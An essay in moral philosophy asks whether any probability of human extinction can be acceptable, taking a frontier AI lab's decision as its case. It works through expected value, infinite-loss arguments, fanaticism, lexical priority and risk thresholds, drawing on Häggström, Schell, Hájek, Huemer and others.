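# Whether any chance of human extinction can be morally acceptable

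## The decision to be judged and the three kinds of answer

A few human undertakings carry some chance of killing everyone. Nuclear tests, particle accelerators and artificial intelligence (AI) have each raised this worry. People who accept that the chance is real still disagree about whether anyone may knowingly take it. Some think no chance of human extinction is acceptable, however small. Others would accept a chance below some limit, and others would weigh it against the undertaking's benefits and the dangers of not going ahead. Companies and governments now face this moral question in practice, because leading AI developers name extinction as a possible result of their work.

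In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) starts with a much smaller gamble. A passenger is riding in a taxi with two close relatives when a canal bridge ahead begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing all four people in the car. The passenger declines, as almost anyone would.

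Refusing the jump requires no special principle. A 1% chance of four deaths is 0.04 deaths on average. If each person in the car has forty years left to live, the group would lose an average of 1.6 years of life in total to save twenty minutes. Someone who only weighs harms against benefits would refuse, and so would someone who would never gamble with lives.

Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, deciding in August 2025 whether to release a new model. Nobody has a reliable figure for the probability that such a model brings disaster. Eight billion people are at risk instead of four people, and the model might also do far more good than saving five minutes. The driver at least asks the passengers, whereas Altman has asked almost nobody. Häggström concludes that all of this obliges Altman to show even more restraint than the driver. That seems fair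 with regard to the unknown probability and the lack of consent. The larger stakes are harder to assess because they include the larger benefit. The jump was easy to refuse because it would save so little time, but a system that cured most diseases would do a great deal of good.

Suppose a laboratory must decide whether to build a new frontier AI system, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose systems in development. Let *p* be the probability, on the available evidence, that building it causes human extinction. Three values of *p* are enough to separate most positions people hold: one in a billion, one in ten thousand, and one in ten.

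People usually compare such gambles by expected value, multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. The middle column below shows the expected number of deaths. The right-hand column replaces the number of people now alive with 10¹⁶, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's conservative estimate, cited by Häggström, of how many humans could still live on Earth.

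| *p* | Expected deaths, 8 billion people alive | Expected lives lost, 10¹⁶ future people |
|---|---|---|
| one in a billion | 8 | 10 million |
| one in ten thousand | 800,000 | 1 trillion |
| one in ten | 800 million | 1,000 trillion |

On a person-affecting view, only effects on people who exist or will exist anyway count, so anyone who holds such a view stops at the middle column. Häggström thinks the right-hand column is an impractical detour when people now alive are in danger.

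Each of these figures is an average over two outcomes, one in which the system kills everyone and one in which it does not. At one in ten thousand the average is 800,000 deaths, but there is no outcome in which the system kills 800,000 people. Häggström calculates an average of 8,000 deaths for one in a million and calls that "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". He still does not treat the calculation as settling the matter. It multiplies a minute probability by an immense stake, as does Pascal's Wager, the argument that even a slim chance of heaven is reason enough to believe in God. Decision theorists have never agreed on when this kind of reasoning is sound.

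Expected deaths also leave out the benefits of building. Write *B* for the benefit if all goes well and *L* for the loss if everyone dies, both measured against not building. The expected value of building is then (1 − *p*)*B* − *pL*, which is positive when *p* is smaller than *B*/(*B* + *L*). The result therefore depends mostly on *B* and *L*, which have to be estimated separately. If the benefit is a thousandth as large as the loss, the break-even point is about one in a thousand, so the laboratory passes at one in ten thousand and fails at one in ten. Someone who thinks the benefit is a fifth as large as the loss can accept even one in ten. If the loss is infinite, as the writer Jonathan Schell argued, no *p* above zero passes.

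### What the probability measures

Human extinction means the death of every human being, with no descendants left. Existential catastrophe is broader and includes both extinction and any permanent loss of humanity's prospects. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) gives the examples of a nuclear war after which advanced civilisation never returns and a worldwide dictatorship that nobody can ever remove. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) add a case in which people stay numerous and prosperous but permanently lose any real influence over where civilisation goes. They also argue that evidence for one of these outcomes is not evidence for another. Humans are scattered across the planet and depend on modern infrastructure to different degrees, so a process that destroyed every government would not kill everyone without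 some further mechanism.

A quoted risk figure may cover more than extinction. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has put at 10–25% the chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", as quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Extinction is one of several outcomes that would fit this description, so the figure is only an upper limit on the chance of extinction.

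On the other side, Greaves also points out that if beings as intelligent and sentient as humans replaced *Homo sapiens*, whether they evolved or people built them, the change need not be a catastrophe from an impartial standpoint. Hendrycks (2026), in *Suicidal Compassion*, warns that utilitarians at AI companies, who judge acts by the total well-being they produce, imagine a cosmos of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to get it. Two people could therefore agree exactly on *p* and still disagree widely about how bad the outcome is.

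A probability must also refer to a period of time or an act. Franzen (2026) reports in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within the next decade above 10%. At a steady rate, 10% a decade is about 1% a year and about 65% a century, so the same danger can sound slight or overwhelming depending on the period chosen. Hubinger's figure also covers everything that every developer does in ten years, whereas *p* is the risk from a single decision by one laboratory. Häggström observes that if a 2% risk is acceptable for one release, it would presumably be acceptable for the next model and for every competitor's model; if the risks are independent, thirty-five such releases make extinction more likely than survival.

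Human extinction has never happened, and the laboratory cannot build its system a million times to see how often it causes extinction, so a probability of "one in ten thousand" cannot be an observed frequency. Greaves distinguishes three kinds of probability that people confuse. A subjective credence is how strongly a person in fact believes something, whether or not the belief is sensible. An objective chance is a feature of the world that does not depend on what anyone knows. An evidential probability is the degree to which a body of evidence supports a claim, or roughly the confidence that a rational person with that evidence would have. The laboratory should be judged by the evidential probability, since decision-makers are responsible only for the evidence they can obtain. The Trinity test of July 1945, the first nuclear detonation, raised the same question as the laboratory's plan.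 Physicists now know that the blast could not have ignited the atmosphere, but those in charge did not know this when they went ahead.

On this reading, a laboratory can lower *p* by learning something, but not by feeling confident. This does not imply that anyone can calculate *p*. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for estimating "P(doom)", the field's slang for the probability that AI brings about an existential catastrophe, and that existing estimates rest on theoretical argument and expert judgement. Häggström responds by putting the burden of proof on developers, who should show before deployment that the risk is small.

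The distinction between imposing a danger and failing to remove one bears on all three answers. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, estimates that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by AI by 0.1%, they would save over eight million lives in expectation. A laboratory that raised the probability by the same amount would cause as many expected deaths. In expected value, declining to help the mathematicians is therefore as bad as building the laboratory's system. Most people judge the two differently, because the laboratory imposes a danger on others, while the person who declines to help only fails to remove one. The absolutist and threshold views limit the dangers that people may impose.

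The distinction is less clear than it looks, though. A commenter on *On extinction risk over time and AI*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, objected that AI changes an existing extinction risk rather than introducing the first one. The background risk is the chance of extinction that remains if the laboratory does not build the system, and the system might lower that risk while adding a danger of its own.

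### Absolutists, threshold-setters and weighers

On the absolutist view, knowingly imposing any *p* above zero is impermissible, whatever the benefits. The philosopher Hans Jonas held a similar view, with a rule against ever staking humanity's existence. *On extinction risk over time and AI* also argues for a similar position. It argues that people who accept one small risk of extinction for a good reason will meet another good reason later, and if they keep accepting, extinction becomes nearly certain. They must therefore stop at some point, and because they could postpone a promised stop forever, they must stop now. The essay allows exceptions where AI would lower the total risk of extinction and where the alternative is a fate worse than extinction.

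The argument assumes that the risks continue without becoming negligible. If each risk were half the one before, a series starting at one in ten thousand would never total more than two in ten thousand. Another commenter suggests that success with AI might bring lasting safety and so end the series.

Strict absolutists have a more immediate problem in ordinary life. Häggström supposes that crossing a street has a probability above 10⁻³⁰ of setting off a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start a world war. If every *p* above zero is forbidden, so is crossing the street. Drawing on Greaves, an absolutist can reply that staying on the kerb is, for all anyone can tell, just as likely to set off a catastrophe, so the pedestrian has no reason to think that crossing adds any risk on balance. The absolutist can then distinguish the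 pedestrian from the laboratory at one in a billion, which does have such a reason.

The threshold view permits imposing *p* only below some limit. In his February 2023 blog post *Should GPT exist?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson called such a limit a "Faust parameter", meaning the highest probability of existential catastrophe that a person would accept in exchange for everyone's learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. Aaronson, who was working at OpenAI at the time, wrote that his might be as high as 0.02. As a limit on *p*, that would let the laboratory build at one in a billion or one in ten thousand, but not at one in ten. It would also allow up to 160 million expected deaths.

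Häggström treats the 2% as a general ceiling, below which Aaronson would see no good reason to halt AI development. But Aaronson originally gave it as the risk he would accept for one particular benefit. Someone might well accept less for a better search engine, so Aaronson's position is partway towards weighing risks against benefits. Häggström also has a limit. He declines to give a figure, but places it far above 10⁻³⁰ and far below the present risk from AI, which he judges to be in double-digit percentages.

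On the weighing view, *p* has no fixed limit and is weighed against benefits and other risks. Bostrom, long known for warnings about AI, now argues that a small chance of extinction could be worth taking if advanced AI helped people escape ageing and death, according to AI Directory, a website that summarised his paper. The writer Nicholas Decker defends weighing in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies* by pointing to everyday conduct. He argues that people who drive to work may run someone over, and people who play outside may catch a disease that goes on to cause extinction, so the fact that an act endangers others doesn't settle whether it is wrong. This is an argument against banning all risk, but a much weaker one against setting a limit, since a driver's risk to others is tiny and most drivers face the same kind of risk themselves.

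Weighing the risk of extinction against the possible gain can lead someone to consider even a high risk. One reader of Häggström's newsletter would "absolutely accept" a 1% risk for a large enough gain and would think seriously about 20%. Häggström doubted that ordinary people would accept this calculation and replied that they should at least be asked first.

The laboratory's case turns on several questions, and some of them make others idle, so it helps to take them in this order:

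1. Does any absolute bar hold? The candidates are that extinction is infinitely bad, that survival outranks every other good, and that nobody may stake humanity's existence without everyone's consent. A defender of the laboratory may answer that it foresees the danger without intending it. If a bar survives, no benefit can license the project.
2. How does the risk of building compare with the background risk?
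3. Is there a probability low enough to tolerate, and who could show that a project falls below it?
4. How much extinction risk, if any, are longer and richer lives worth?
5. What weight should a judge give to the many people who refuse to trade human survival for anything?
6. What do the answers imply for frontier AI, at the probabilities its own leaders cite, and what rules would put them into practice?

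## Testing the argument that extinction is infinitely bad

The best-known argument that no chance of extinction is acceptable comes from the nuclear arms race. Schell (1982), in *The Fate of the Earth*, described what the world's fifty thousand or so warheads might do to the ozone layer, the climate and the food chain, and concluded that a full-scale war could end the human species. He then argued that the mere possibility was enough to settle what people should do. His reasoning has four steps:

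1. Human extinction would be an infinite loss.
2. A fraction of an infinite loss is still infinite.
3. A full-scale nuclear war would carry some chance of extinction, even if only a small one.
4. People must therefore treat the possibility that such a war would end the species as morally the same as the certainty that it would, and nobody has a right to take the gamble.

Only the third step is about nuclear weapons, so the same reasoning would apply to the laboratory's one-in-a-billion risk. Martin (1983) noticed this early on in *The fate of extinction arguments*, a critique from within the peace movement, and suggested that biological warfare and genetic engineering might be greater threats. He mainly disputed the third step. He thought a nuclear war might at worst kill 500 million people directly and several hundred million more through hunger and economic breakdown, leaving about four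 billion alive. He found nothing in Schell's sources to suggest that extinction was more than a remote possibility. But Schell had already granted that extinction might be unlikely, and if his first two steps hold, even a remote possibility is enough for his argument.

Schell called the mathematics an analogy and described the stake as "humanly speaking, infinite". He wanted to stop people from treating extinction as one more improbable accident, like the risks of everyday life. But he relies on the multiplication to get from the claim that extinction would be terrible to the claim that no chance of it is acceptable, so that step needs checking.

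### Multiplying by infinity

If the loss *L* is infinite, the expected value of building, (1 − *p*)*B* − *pL*, is minus infinity when *p* is one in a billion, when *p* is one in ten, and when extinction is certain. The laboratory would therefore gain nothing from a year of safety work that cut *p* from one in ten to one in a billion. The size of the benefit *B* would also make no difference.

Refusing to build the system also has an expected value of minus infinity, because some background risk of extinction remains without it, so building and not building tie. The same problem arises in Schell's own case. He imagined a council with the power to destroy every nuclear weapon, then the factories, then the factories that make the factories, and finally the manuals. People who understood physics could still rebuild all of it. A disarmed world would therefore still carry some risk of extinction,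 and on a literal reading of the argument it would be no better than an armed one.

Pascal's Wager, which gives belief in God an infinite expected reward and disbelief only a finite one, breaks down in the same way. Hájek (2003) showed in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager* that the conclusion does not follow even if one grants every premise. Someone could toss a coin and believe only if it lands heads. Half of infinity is infinity, so this plan has the same expected reward as belief, and so does a plan to believe only if a lottery ticket wins. Even ignoring the question and going for a beer has the same expected reward, because a person who does so still has some chance of ending up a believer. Every act therefore carries some chance of an infinite gain, just as every act in Schell's case carries some chance of an infinite loss.

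The natural repair is to compare the probabilities first. The philosopher George Schlesinger proposed this for Pascal's argument, saying that when several options have an infinite expected reward, we should choose the one most likely to bring the reward. Hájek objects that this adds a new principle to the argument, and looks for ways to make the expected values themselves differ when the probabilities do. One way is to use the surreal numbers, which include infinite quantities of different sizes. If ω is an infinite number, then ω/6 is smaller than ω/2, and a one-in-a-billion chance of losing ω is a smaller expected loss than a one-in-ten chance. Another is to give every option two scores, one for the chance of salvation and one for everything else, and use the second only to break ties in the first.

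For the laboratory, the first score would be humanity's chance of survival and the second would cover all other benefits. A one-in-a-billion risk of extinction is then better than a one-in-ten risk, so safety work is again worth doing. But the argument no longer relies on infinite value, because Hájek's two-score version makes salvation worth a single unit on its own scale. It instead needs a separate defence of the claim that survival has lexical priority, meaning that no amount of any other good can make up for even the slightest reduction in the chance of survival.

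Putting survival first would also require the laboratory to build the system whenever humanity's total chance of survival is higher with it than without it, even if the system's own risk is one in ten. It would also justify any act, however cruel, that made extinction slightly less likely, but Schell explicitly denied that preventing extinction excuses everything.

### Whether the loss is infinite

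One of Schell's reasons for the first step is that extinction would prevent future people from being born. He compares two cases. In one, a war kills billions but leaves a few million survivors. In the other, a substance sterilises everyone but does no other harm. The substance would not shorten anyone's life, yet the species would die out, so extinction involves a loss beyond the deaths of the living.

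This is a good reason to think the loss is larger than eight billion deaths, but not that it is infinite. Schell writes of an infinite number of possible people, most of whom would never have existed anyway. Extinction takes away only the lives that people would otherwise have lived, and as Hájek remarks in passing, the human race will surely not last forever. A finite number of lives, each of finite value, adds up to a finite loss. And if extinction were an infinite loss and humanity is bound to die out eventually, that loss is coming whatever anyone does. A laboratory that caused extinction would only bring it forward by a finite number of years.

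Schell also thinks that extinction differs in kind from other losses. He takes from the philosopher Hannah Arendt the idea of a common world, the institutions, works and knowledge that outlast each person. Every other risk leaves that world in place, whereas extinction would end all human purposes at once. That loss would be total, but a total loss can still be finite. People who die also lose everything they might have had, yet people reasonably accept small risks of death every day. Schell could answer that others may continue a dead person's projects. That is true, and it makes extinction worse, but it doesn't make extinction infinitely bad.

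Schell's most interesting reason is that nobody can measure humanity's worth, because all standards of worth are human. Nothing is useful unless it is useful to someone, and the same goes for justice and beauty. He even says that we cannot call the end of the world bad in any simple or unqualified sense. Someone who accepts this should not assign the loss any value, including minus infinity, which would make extinction worse than every finite loss. If humanity's worth has no measure, there is nothing to multiply by *p*, and Schell needs a different argument for refusing the gamble.

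However, the infinity is harder to remove than these objections suggest. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) discusses the physicist Freeman Dyson's proposal that, in a universe with the right structure, computers that hibernated between bursts of activity could run forever on a finite supply of energy. Minds running on them might never die out. Our universe probably lacks that structure. But if someone gives an endless, infinitely valuable future even one chance in a million, the expected loss from extinction is still infinite, because a millionth of infinity is infinity, and the ties return.

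A person can avoid this by holding that total value has a limit, which it never passes because each further century of flourishing adds less and less. Even an endless future then has finite value, so the loss from extinction is finite and *p* matters again. This view has its own problems, which become clearer when the stakes are finite but enormous.

### An astronomical but finite loss

Derek Parfit made the finite case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the greater difference is between peace and the 99% war. Parfit thought the difference between killing 99% and killing everyone was very much greater, because the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and civilisation is only a few thousand years old.

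The ties disappear when the numbers are finite. Suppose that extinction would prevent Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives, and that the laboratory's system would save all eight billion people now alive from an early death. The break-even probability of extinction, *B*/(*B* + *L*), is then about 8 × 10⁻⁷, or slightly less than one in a million. The expected benefit far exceeds the expected loss if the risk is one in a billion, but falls short of it if the risk is one in ten thousand.

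The verdict depends heavily on the estimate of future lives. Bostrom's other figures assume that humans will settle distant galaxies or live as software. Häggström points out that some are so large that even a 10⁻³⁰ probability of extinction would mean trillions of lives lost in expectation. That requires at least 10⁴² future lives, which lowers the break-even point to about one in 10³². The laboratory then fails the test with a risk of one in a billion, and Häggström's pedestrian may well fail too. In practice, this is as strict as Schell's rule. But if the laboratory's system made a future of 10⁴² lives more likely, that gain would belong in *B*, which might then be as enormous as *L*.

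Economists ran into a related problem over climate change. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), Martin Weitzman asked how much people should give up now to secure a little more consumption in a future that might be disastrous. He used a standard assumption that an extra unit of consumption is worth *C*^(−η) to someone who consumes *C*, where η is a positive number measuring risk aversion. The value of the extra unit therefore grows without limit as future consumption falls towards zero.

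Weitzman then supposed that people must estimate how variable the future is from a limited number of observations. Their uncertainty gives the probability distribution a "fat tail", which means that the probabilities of worse and worse outcomes shrink slowly. On a logarithmic scale of consumption, the value of an extra unit rises exponentially as outcomes worsen, while their probability falls only as a power law. The value grows faster than the probability shrinks, so the expected value of an extra unit is infinite. Weitzman called this the dismal theorem.

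William Nordhaus objected in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that, on these assumptions, a society should pay an unlimited amount to remove an infinitesimal chance of zero consumption. In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011), Robert Pindyck argued that it makes little sense for the worth of an extra unit of consumption to rise without limit, and showed that any cap on it makes the expected value finite, whether or not the tail is fat. Weitzman himself recognised that a practical calculation needs some such bound and that the answer depends heavily on where it is set. The critics' point also applies to the laboratory case. However little anyone knows about *p*, it cannot be greater than one, so *pL* is finite whenever *L* is, though ignorance about *p* can still justify a great deal of caution.

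### Recklessness, timidity and intransitivity

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that these difficulties can't be avoided just by replacing expected value with another method. In their example, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that is good for ten years but works only with probability 0.999. That seems a good trade, so the person accepts. The devil then offers a hundred years with probability 0.999², and keeps making offers, each time multiplying the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

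| Trades made | Years of happy life if the ticket works | Probability that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 0.37 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than 10⁻²¹ |

Every trade makes the expected number of years 9.99 times larger. After 50,000 trades the person is all but certain to die that night.

The tickets could also be AI systems, each of which would make humanity's future ten times longer and add about a 0.1% chance of extinction. As in Häggström's series of releases, a laboratory that approved them one at a time would almost certainly cause extinction eventually.

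Beckstead and Thomas prove that there are only three ways to respond to this chain of trades. The first is to accept all of it, which requires a theory they call reckless. On a reckless theory, a tiny chance of a large enough gain is better than any sure thing. The second is to refuse one of the trades, which requires a timid theory. On a timid theory, there is a point at which no increase in the gain makes up for a tiny drop in its probability. The third is to give up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. A person who does this can approve of every trade and still prefer the first ticket to the last, but can no longer judge a series of decisions by judging each step.

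Maximizing expected value is reckless whenever there is no limit to how valuable an outcome can be, as the astronomical argument against the laboratory assumes. Recklessness also brings back the problem of infinite value, because if a tiny chance of a long enough future is better than a good future for certain, a tiny chance of an endless future must be better too. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who could build a utopia but spend nearly everything searching for infinite value, which they are almost sure is impossible but never quite rule out. The practical effect may be milder, at least in the present, because the best way to reach an infinitely good future, if there is one, is probably to keep humanity alive and flourishing, which we also have ordinary reasons to do.

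Timidity seems to suit the laboratory's opponents better. If value has a ceiling and humanity's future is already likely to come close to it, then no improvement that the laboratory promises can be worth much extra risk. But Beckstead and Thomas have a second chain that makes timidity hard to accept. It starts with a project that has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. The first change gives the project, if it succeeds, a 99% chance of saving 10,000 lives and a 1% chance of saving only 999. This is surely an improvement. Each later change multiplies the larger number of lives by ten and reduces the smaller by one. After 1,000 changes, the project has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and otherwise saves nobody. If every change was an improvement, the final project is better than the first. Anyone who thinks that no number of lives could compensate for a drop from 10% to 9.9% has to say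 which change made things worse.

A ceiling on value also makes the importance of what happens on Earth depend on what happens elsewhere. If remote galaxies have long been full of flourishing beings, the universe may already be close to the ceiling, and ending extreme poverty on Earth would add almost nothing. Beckstead and Thomas find that implausible. Even more strangely, human extinction would hardly matter if enough other beings were doing well far away.

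In the blog post *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel concludes instead that formal decision theory fails when values are huge, and that people can then do without it, as humans did for most of their history, without being irrational. This is reasonable in the devil example, since anyone can see that the last ticket is worthless. It helps less in the laboratory example, because a judge without the theory still has to decide whether a one-in-a-billion chance is acceptable, and people have had no practice using common sense to answer that question.

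### The case for fanaticism

Wilkinson accepts the reckless conclusion, which he calls fanaticism, though he admits that letting tiny probabilities of enormous stakes decide every choice seems intuitively wrong to him. In his main example, a donor can spend $2,000 on bed nets that will certainly save one person from malaria, or on research into Dyson's endless computation, which has a tiny chance of creating infinitely many blissful lives. A fanatic thinks the research is the better choice, however small the chance.

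Wilkinson's first reply is that intuitions about small probabilities are poor evidence. He cites a study in which many people rated an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm as no worse than one with no risk. In another, jurors were as ready to convict on fingerprint evidence when the chance of a false match was one in a hundred as when it was one in a million. If people are insensitive to these differences, their intuitions about a one-in-a-billion chance are unlikely to be reliable. This is equally a problem for those who dismiss such a chance of extinction and those who are sure it is monstrous.

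He also argues for fanaticism without assuming expected value. One of his arguments is a chain of trades much like the devil's, and he concedes that an opponent could refuse one of the trades and accept the odd result. He puts more weight on other consequences of rejecting fanaticism. An opponent's ranking of two options would have to depend on remote events that neither option affects, including events in ancient Egypt. Opponents would also often have to reject a ranking they already know they would accept if they learned more. These are serious problems, and they make it difficult to dismiss a chance of extinction merely because it is tiny.

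Wilkinson is less convincing on the objection that people live only once. The philosopher Bradley Monton argued that maximising expected value is a good policy over a long series of gambles, but that nobody lives long enough to win the most improbable ones. Wilkinson answers that morality concerns how the whole world goes, and that with countless people making decisions, even fanatical choices will eventually succeed if there are enough of them. That may be true of charitable donations, because other donors can still try after one fails, but if the laboratory loses its gamble, nobody will be left to make another.

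Even if Wilkinson is right, fanaticism does not support an absolute bar on risking extinction. A fanatic has strong reason to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of losing an immense future, but the same reasoning applies to small chances of immense gains. However close *p* is to certainty, some possible future would be good enough to justify the risk, and a laboratory would only have to persuade the fanatic that its system might bring about that future.

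## Testing whether survival outranks every other good

A person can reject the claim that extinction is infinitely bad and still hold that survival outranks every other good. The philosopher John Rawls called this kind of ranking lexical, because it works like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. When most people refuse to risk human extinction, they probably have something closer to this ranking in mind than infinite value.

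### Infinite, first in rank, or incomparable

People who think extinction is a special kind of loss often treat three different claims as one: that it is infinitely bad, that avoiding it has lexical priority, and that it is incomparable with other losses. Unlike infinite badness, lexical priority is only about order, not size. Lee-Stronach (2018) points out in *Morality Under Risk* that someone who ranks one consideration above any quantity of another has not said how much more important it is. Infinite numbers are one way to represent the ranking, but they create ties that the ranking does not require.

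Incomparability conflicts with lexical priority. Two things are incomparable when neither is better and they are not equally good. If survival outranks every cure, then survival is better, so the two are comparable.

The two views reject different standard assumptions in decision theory. Believers in lexical priority reject continuity, the assumption that if survival with the laboratory's system is better than survival without it, and both are better than extinction, then some *p* above zero makes building exactly as good as not building. They think no *p* above zero is low enough for that. Believers in incomparability reject completeness, the assumption that, of any two options, either one is better or they are equally good.

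Suppose the laboratory finds that its system would also cure malaria. If building the system and not building it had been equally good, this benefit would make building it better. But if the two options had been incomparable, they might still be, because improving one option slightly doesn't always make it comparable with the other.

Incomparability alone therefore does not make the project impermissible. Under the general rule in Lee-Stronach's *Morality, Uncertainty*, an act is permissible unless some alternative defeats it. If neither building nor refusing is better, neither defeats the other, and the laboratory may do either. Taken alone, Schell's remark that humanity's worth has no measure would leave the laboratory free to build and rule out only needless danger. If two designs bring the same benefits and one is more likely to kill everyone, the safer design defeats the riskier one.

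A prohibition needs a further premise, such as the rule that nobody may impose a loss on others unless the gain is better than the loss. The laboratory fails this test, because a gain that is incomparable with a loss is not better than it. But many ordinary projects fail it too. If a human life is incomparable with convenience, as many people feel, the premise forbids building any road on which someone is likely to die. Restricting the premise to losses that end humanity avoids this result, but it gives survival a special status without explaining why survival should have one.

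The natural explanation for ranking survival above every other good is that all other human goods depend on it. This dependence makes survival enormously valuable but does not give it lexical priority. Something that is valuable because it makes other goods possible is worth as much as those goods, so a probability *p* of losing it carries the ordinary expected loss *pL*, where *L* is their total value. Anyone who defends lexical priority has to claim that survival matters beyond what it makes possible.

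### Extending the ranking to risk

A ranking of outcomes tells the laboratory not to cause certain extinction for any benefit, which it was never proposing to do. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, asks what such rankings imply when there is only a probability of losing the higher good. He has in mind a wide range of theories, including Kant's view that promises bind whatever the consequences and Elizabeth Anscombe's view that nobody may ever knowingly punish an innocent person. He finds three possible answers:

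1. **Zero tolerance.** Any probability above zero rules the act out, however large the benefits.
2. **Maximal tolerance.** Only certainty rules the act out. Below that, large enough benefits can justify it.
3. **A threshold.** Large enough benefits can justify a probability below some limit, but nothing can justify one above it.

Huemer objects to zero tolerance for risk because almost any act has some chance of being almost any kind of act. Anything people do might break a promise they have forgotten, so if the duty to keep promises is absolute and allows no risk, every act is wrong. A court that never risked punishing an innocent person could never punish anyone. Häggström's pedestrian faces the same problem with the risk of extinction.

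Someone who ranks survival above every other good can improve on zero tolerance by comparing options. Huemer contrasts an act that might violate the higher requirement with one that certainly will not, but nobody has an option that certainly avoids extinction. With Hájek's two scores, they can follow a more workable rule and choose the option that makes survival most likely, using other goods to break ties. Lee-Stronach defends this rule with the example of an official who sets a speed limit and ranks public safety above passengers' enjoyment of speed. Both the old limit and a higher one put pedestrians at some risk, but the official can still choose the safer one.

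This avoids paralysis but leaves other goods with almost no influence, because two options almost never carry exactly the same chance of survival. Money for a school or hospice could nearly always do slightly more for survival if spent on asteroid detection. Huemer finds the same result in Derek Parfit's suggestion that no amount of lesser goods could make up for losing the best things in life, such as Mozart's music. Almost anyone has some tiny chance of producing a masterpiece with enough training, so under zero tolerance all charitable money should go to art.

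Maximal tolerance has the opposite defect. Nothing is ever quite certain to cause extinction, so a priority that required certainty would never apply to a real decision. A laboratory could go ahead with work that had a nine-in-ten chance of causing extinction if the promised benefits were large enough. Huemer says this defeats the purpose of having a priority.

### Two projects and two skiers

Thresholds are closer to common sense. Suppose the limit is one in a million, leaving aside how anyone would choose it, and the laboratory has two projects, each with large benefits and a 0.9-in-a-million chance of causing extinction. Each project is under the limit, but if the risks are independent, the chance that at least one causes extinction is 1 − (1 − 0.0000009)², or about 1.8 in a million. That is over the limit, so the laboratory may carry out either project but not both.

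This is the agglomeration problem. Huemer thinks this result violates the very plausible principle that if a person may do A whether or not they do B, and may do B whether or not they do A, then they may do both. The words "whether or not" exclude cases in which the acts interfere with each other. For example, a bomb-disposal officer might defuse a bomb by cutting either of two wires but set it off by cutting both. The laboratory's projects do not interfere in this way, since neither makes the other more dangerous.

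Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raised the problem with a case about two skiers. In the version Tarsney gives in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, the skiers are coming down different paths on a mountain, and each is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. A marksman can stop them only by shooting them. The marksman believes that one should kill a deliberate attacker to save the victims, but must never kill someone endangering them innocently. The marksman doesn't know either skier's intentions. Suppose the marksman should shoot only when the chance of killing an innocent person is no more than 10%, and each skier has a 9% chance of being innocent. Then the marksman should shoot the first skier and should shoot the second. But the chance that at least one is innocent is about 17%, so the marksman should not shoot both.

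One reply is that the acts are not morally independent, because once the first project has gone ahead, the second would take the total risk over the limit. Huemer answers with the example of criminal trials, where even a very cautious court would eventually exceed any limit on the total risk of punishing an innocent person. If other people's acts count towards the total, juries would have to demand stronger proof each time another jury convicts. The standard of proof would instead depend on how often a juror has served before if only one's own acts count.

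A shared total seems less absurd for extinction. A court that wrongs one defendant can still treat the next one fairly, but a single failure by any laboratory would cause extinction, so it makes sense to ask how much risk all the laboratories are running together. It is harder to decide whether the total should include risks that humanity has already survived. A project that ended safely last year no longer endangers anyone, so a laboratory that considers only future risk can start a second project, and later a third, without ever exceeding the limit. At a risk of 0.9 in a million per project, it would take about 770,000 projects to make extinction more likely than not, so the worry is rather theoretical. At Häggström's 2% per release, it would take thirty-five releases. Counting the risks already survived would stop the series, but it would mean refusing a project because of dangers that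 no longer exist.

Patrick Hawley proposed in 2008 that a person should first strike out every option that exceeds the limit, then choose the best of the rest. The laboratory would strike out doing both projects and pick the better one. Lee-Stronach objects that sometimes every option exceeds the limit. In his example, a doctor has thirty patients, each 90% likely to respond well to one drug and 10% likely to respond well to another. The chance that the first drug suits all thirty is only about 4%, so giving it to everyone will almost certainly harm someone, yet every other plan is worse. The laboratory has the same problem if the background risk of extinction is already above one in a million, because Hawley's rule then strikes out even the option of not building. To avoid this, the limit has to apply to the risk that a project adds.

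In *Morality, Uncertainty*, Lee-Stronach proves a more general result about theories that judge an act by its own features and ignore the alternatives. If such a theory allows some risks and forbids others, it needs some fixed limit, and its verdict on the same conduct can then depend on whether that conduct is described as one act or several. It also fails when every available option exceeds the limit. If the laboratory had to build one of two systems, with risks of one in ten and one in a thousand, a limit of one in a million would forbid both equally, though the second is plainly better. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to judge a project by *p* alone.

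### Limits for each person

Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied to the skier case in 2008 by applying the threshold to each person. Lee-Stronach explains that on their view only individuals have rights, so the marksman should consider the risk of wronging each skier separately, rather than the combined risk of wronging one or the other. Each skier's risk stays at 9%, so the marksman may shoot both.

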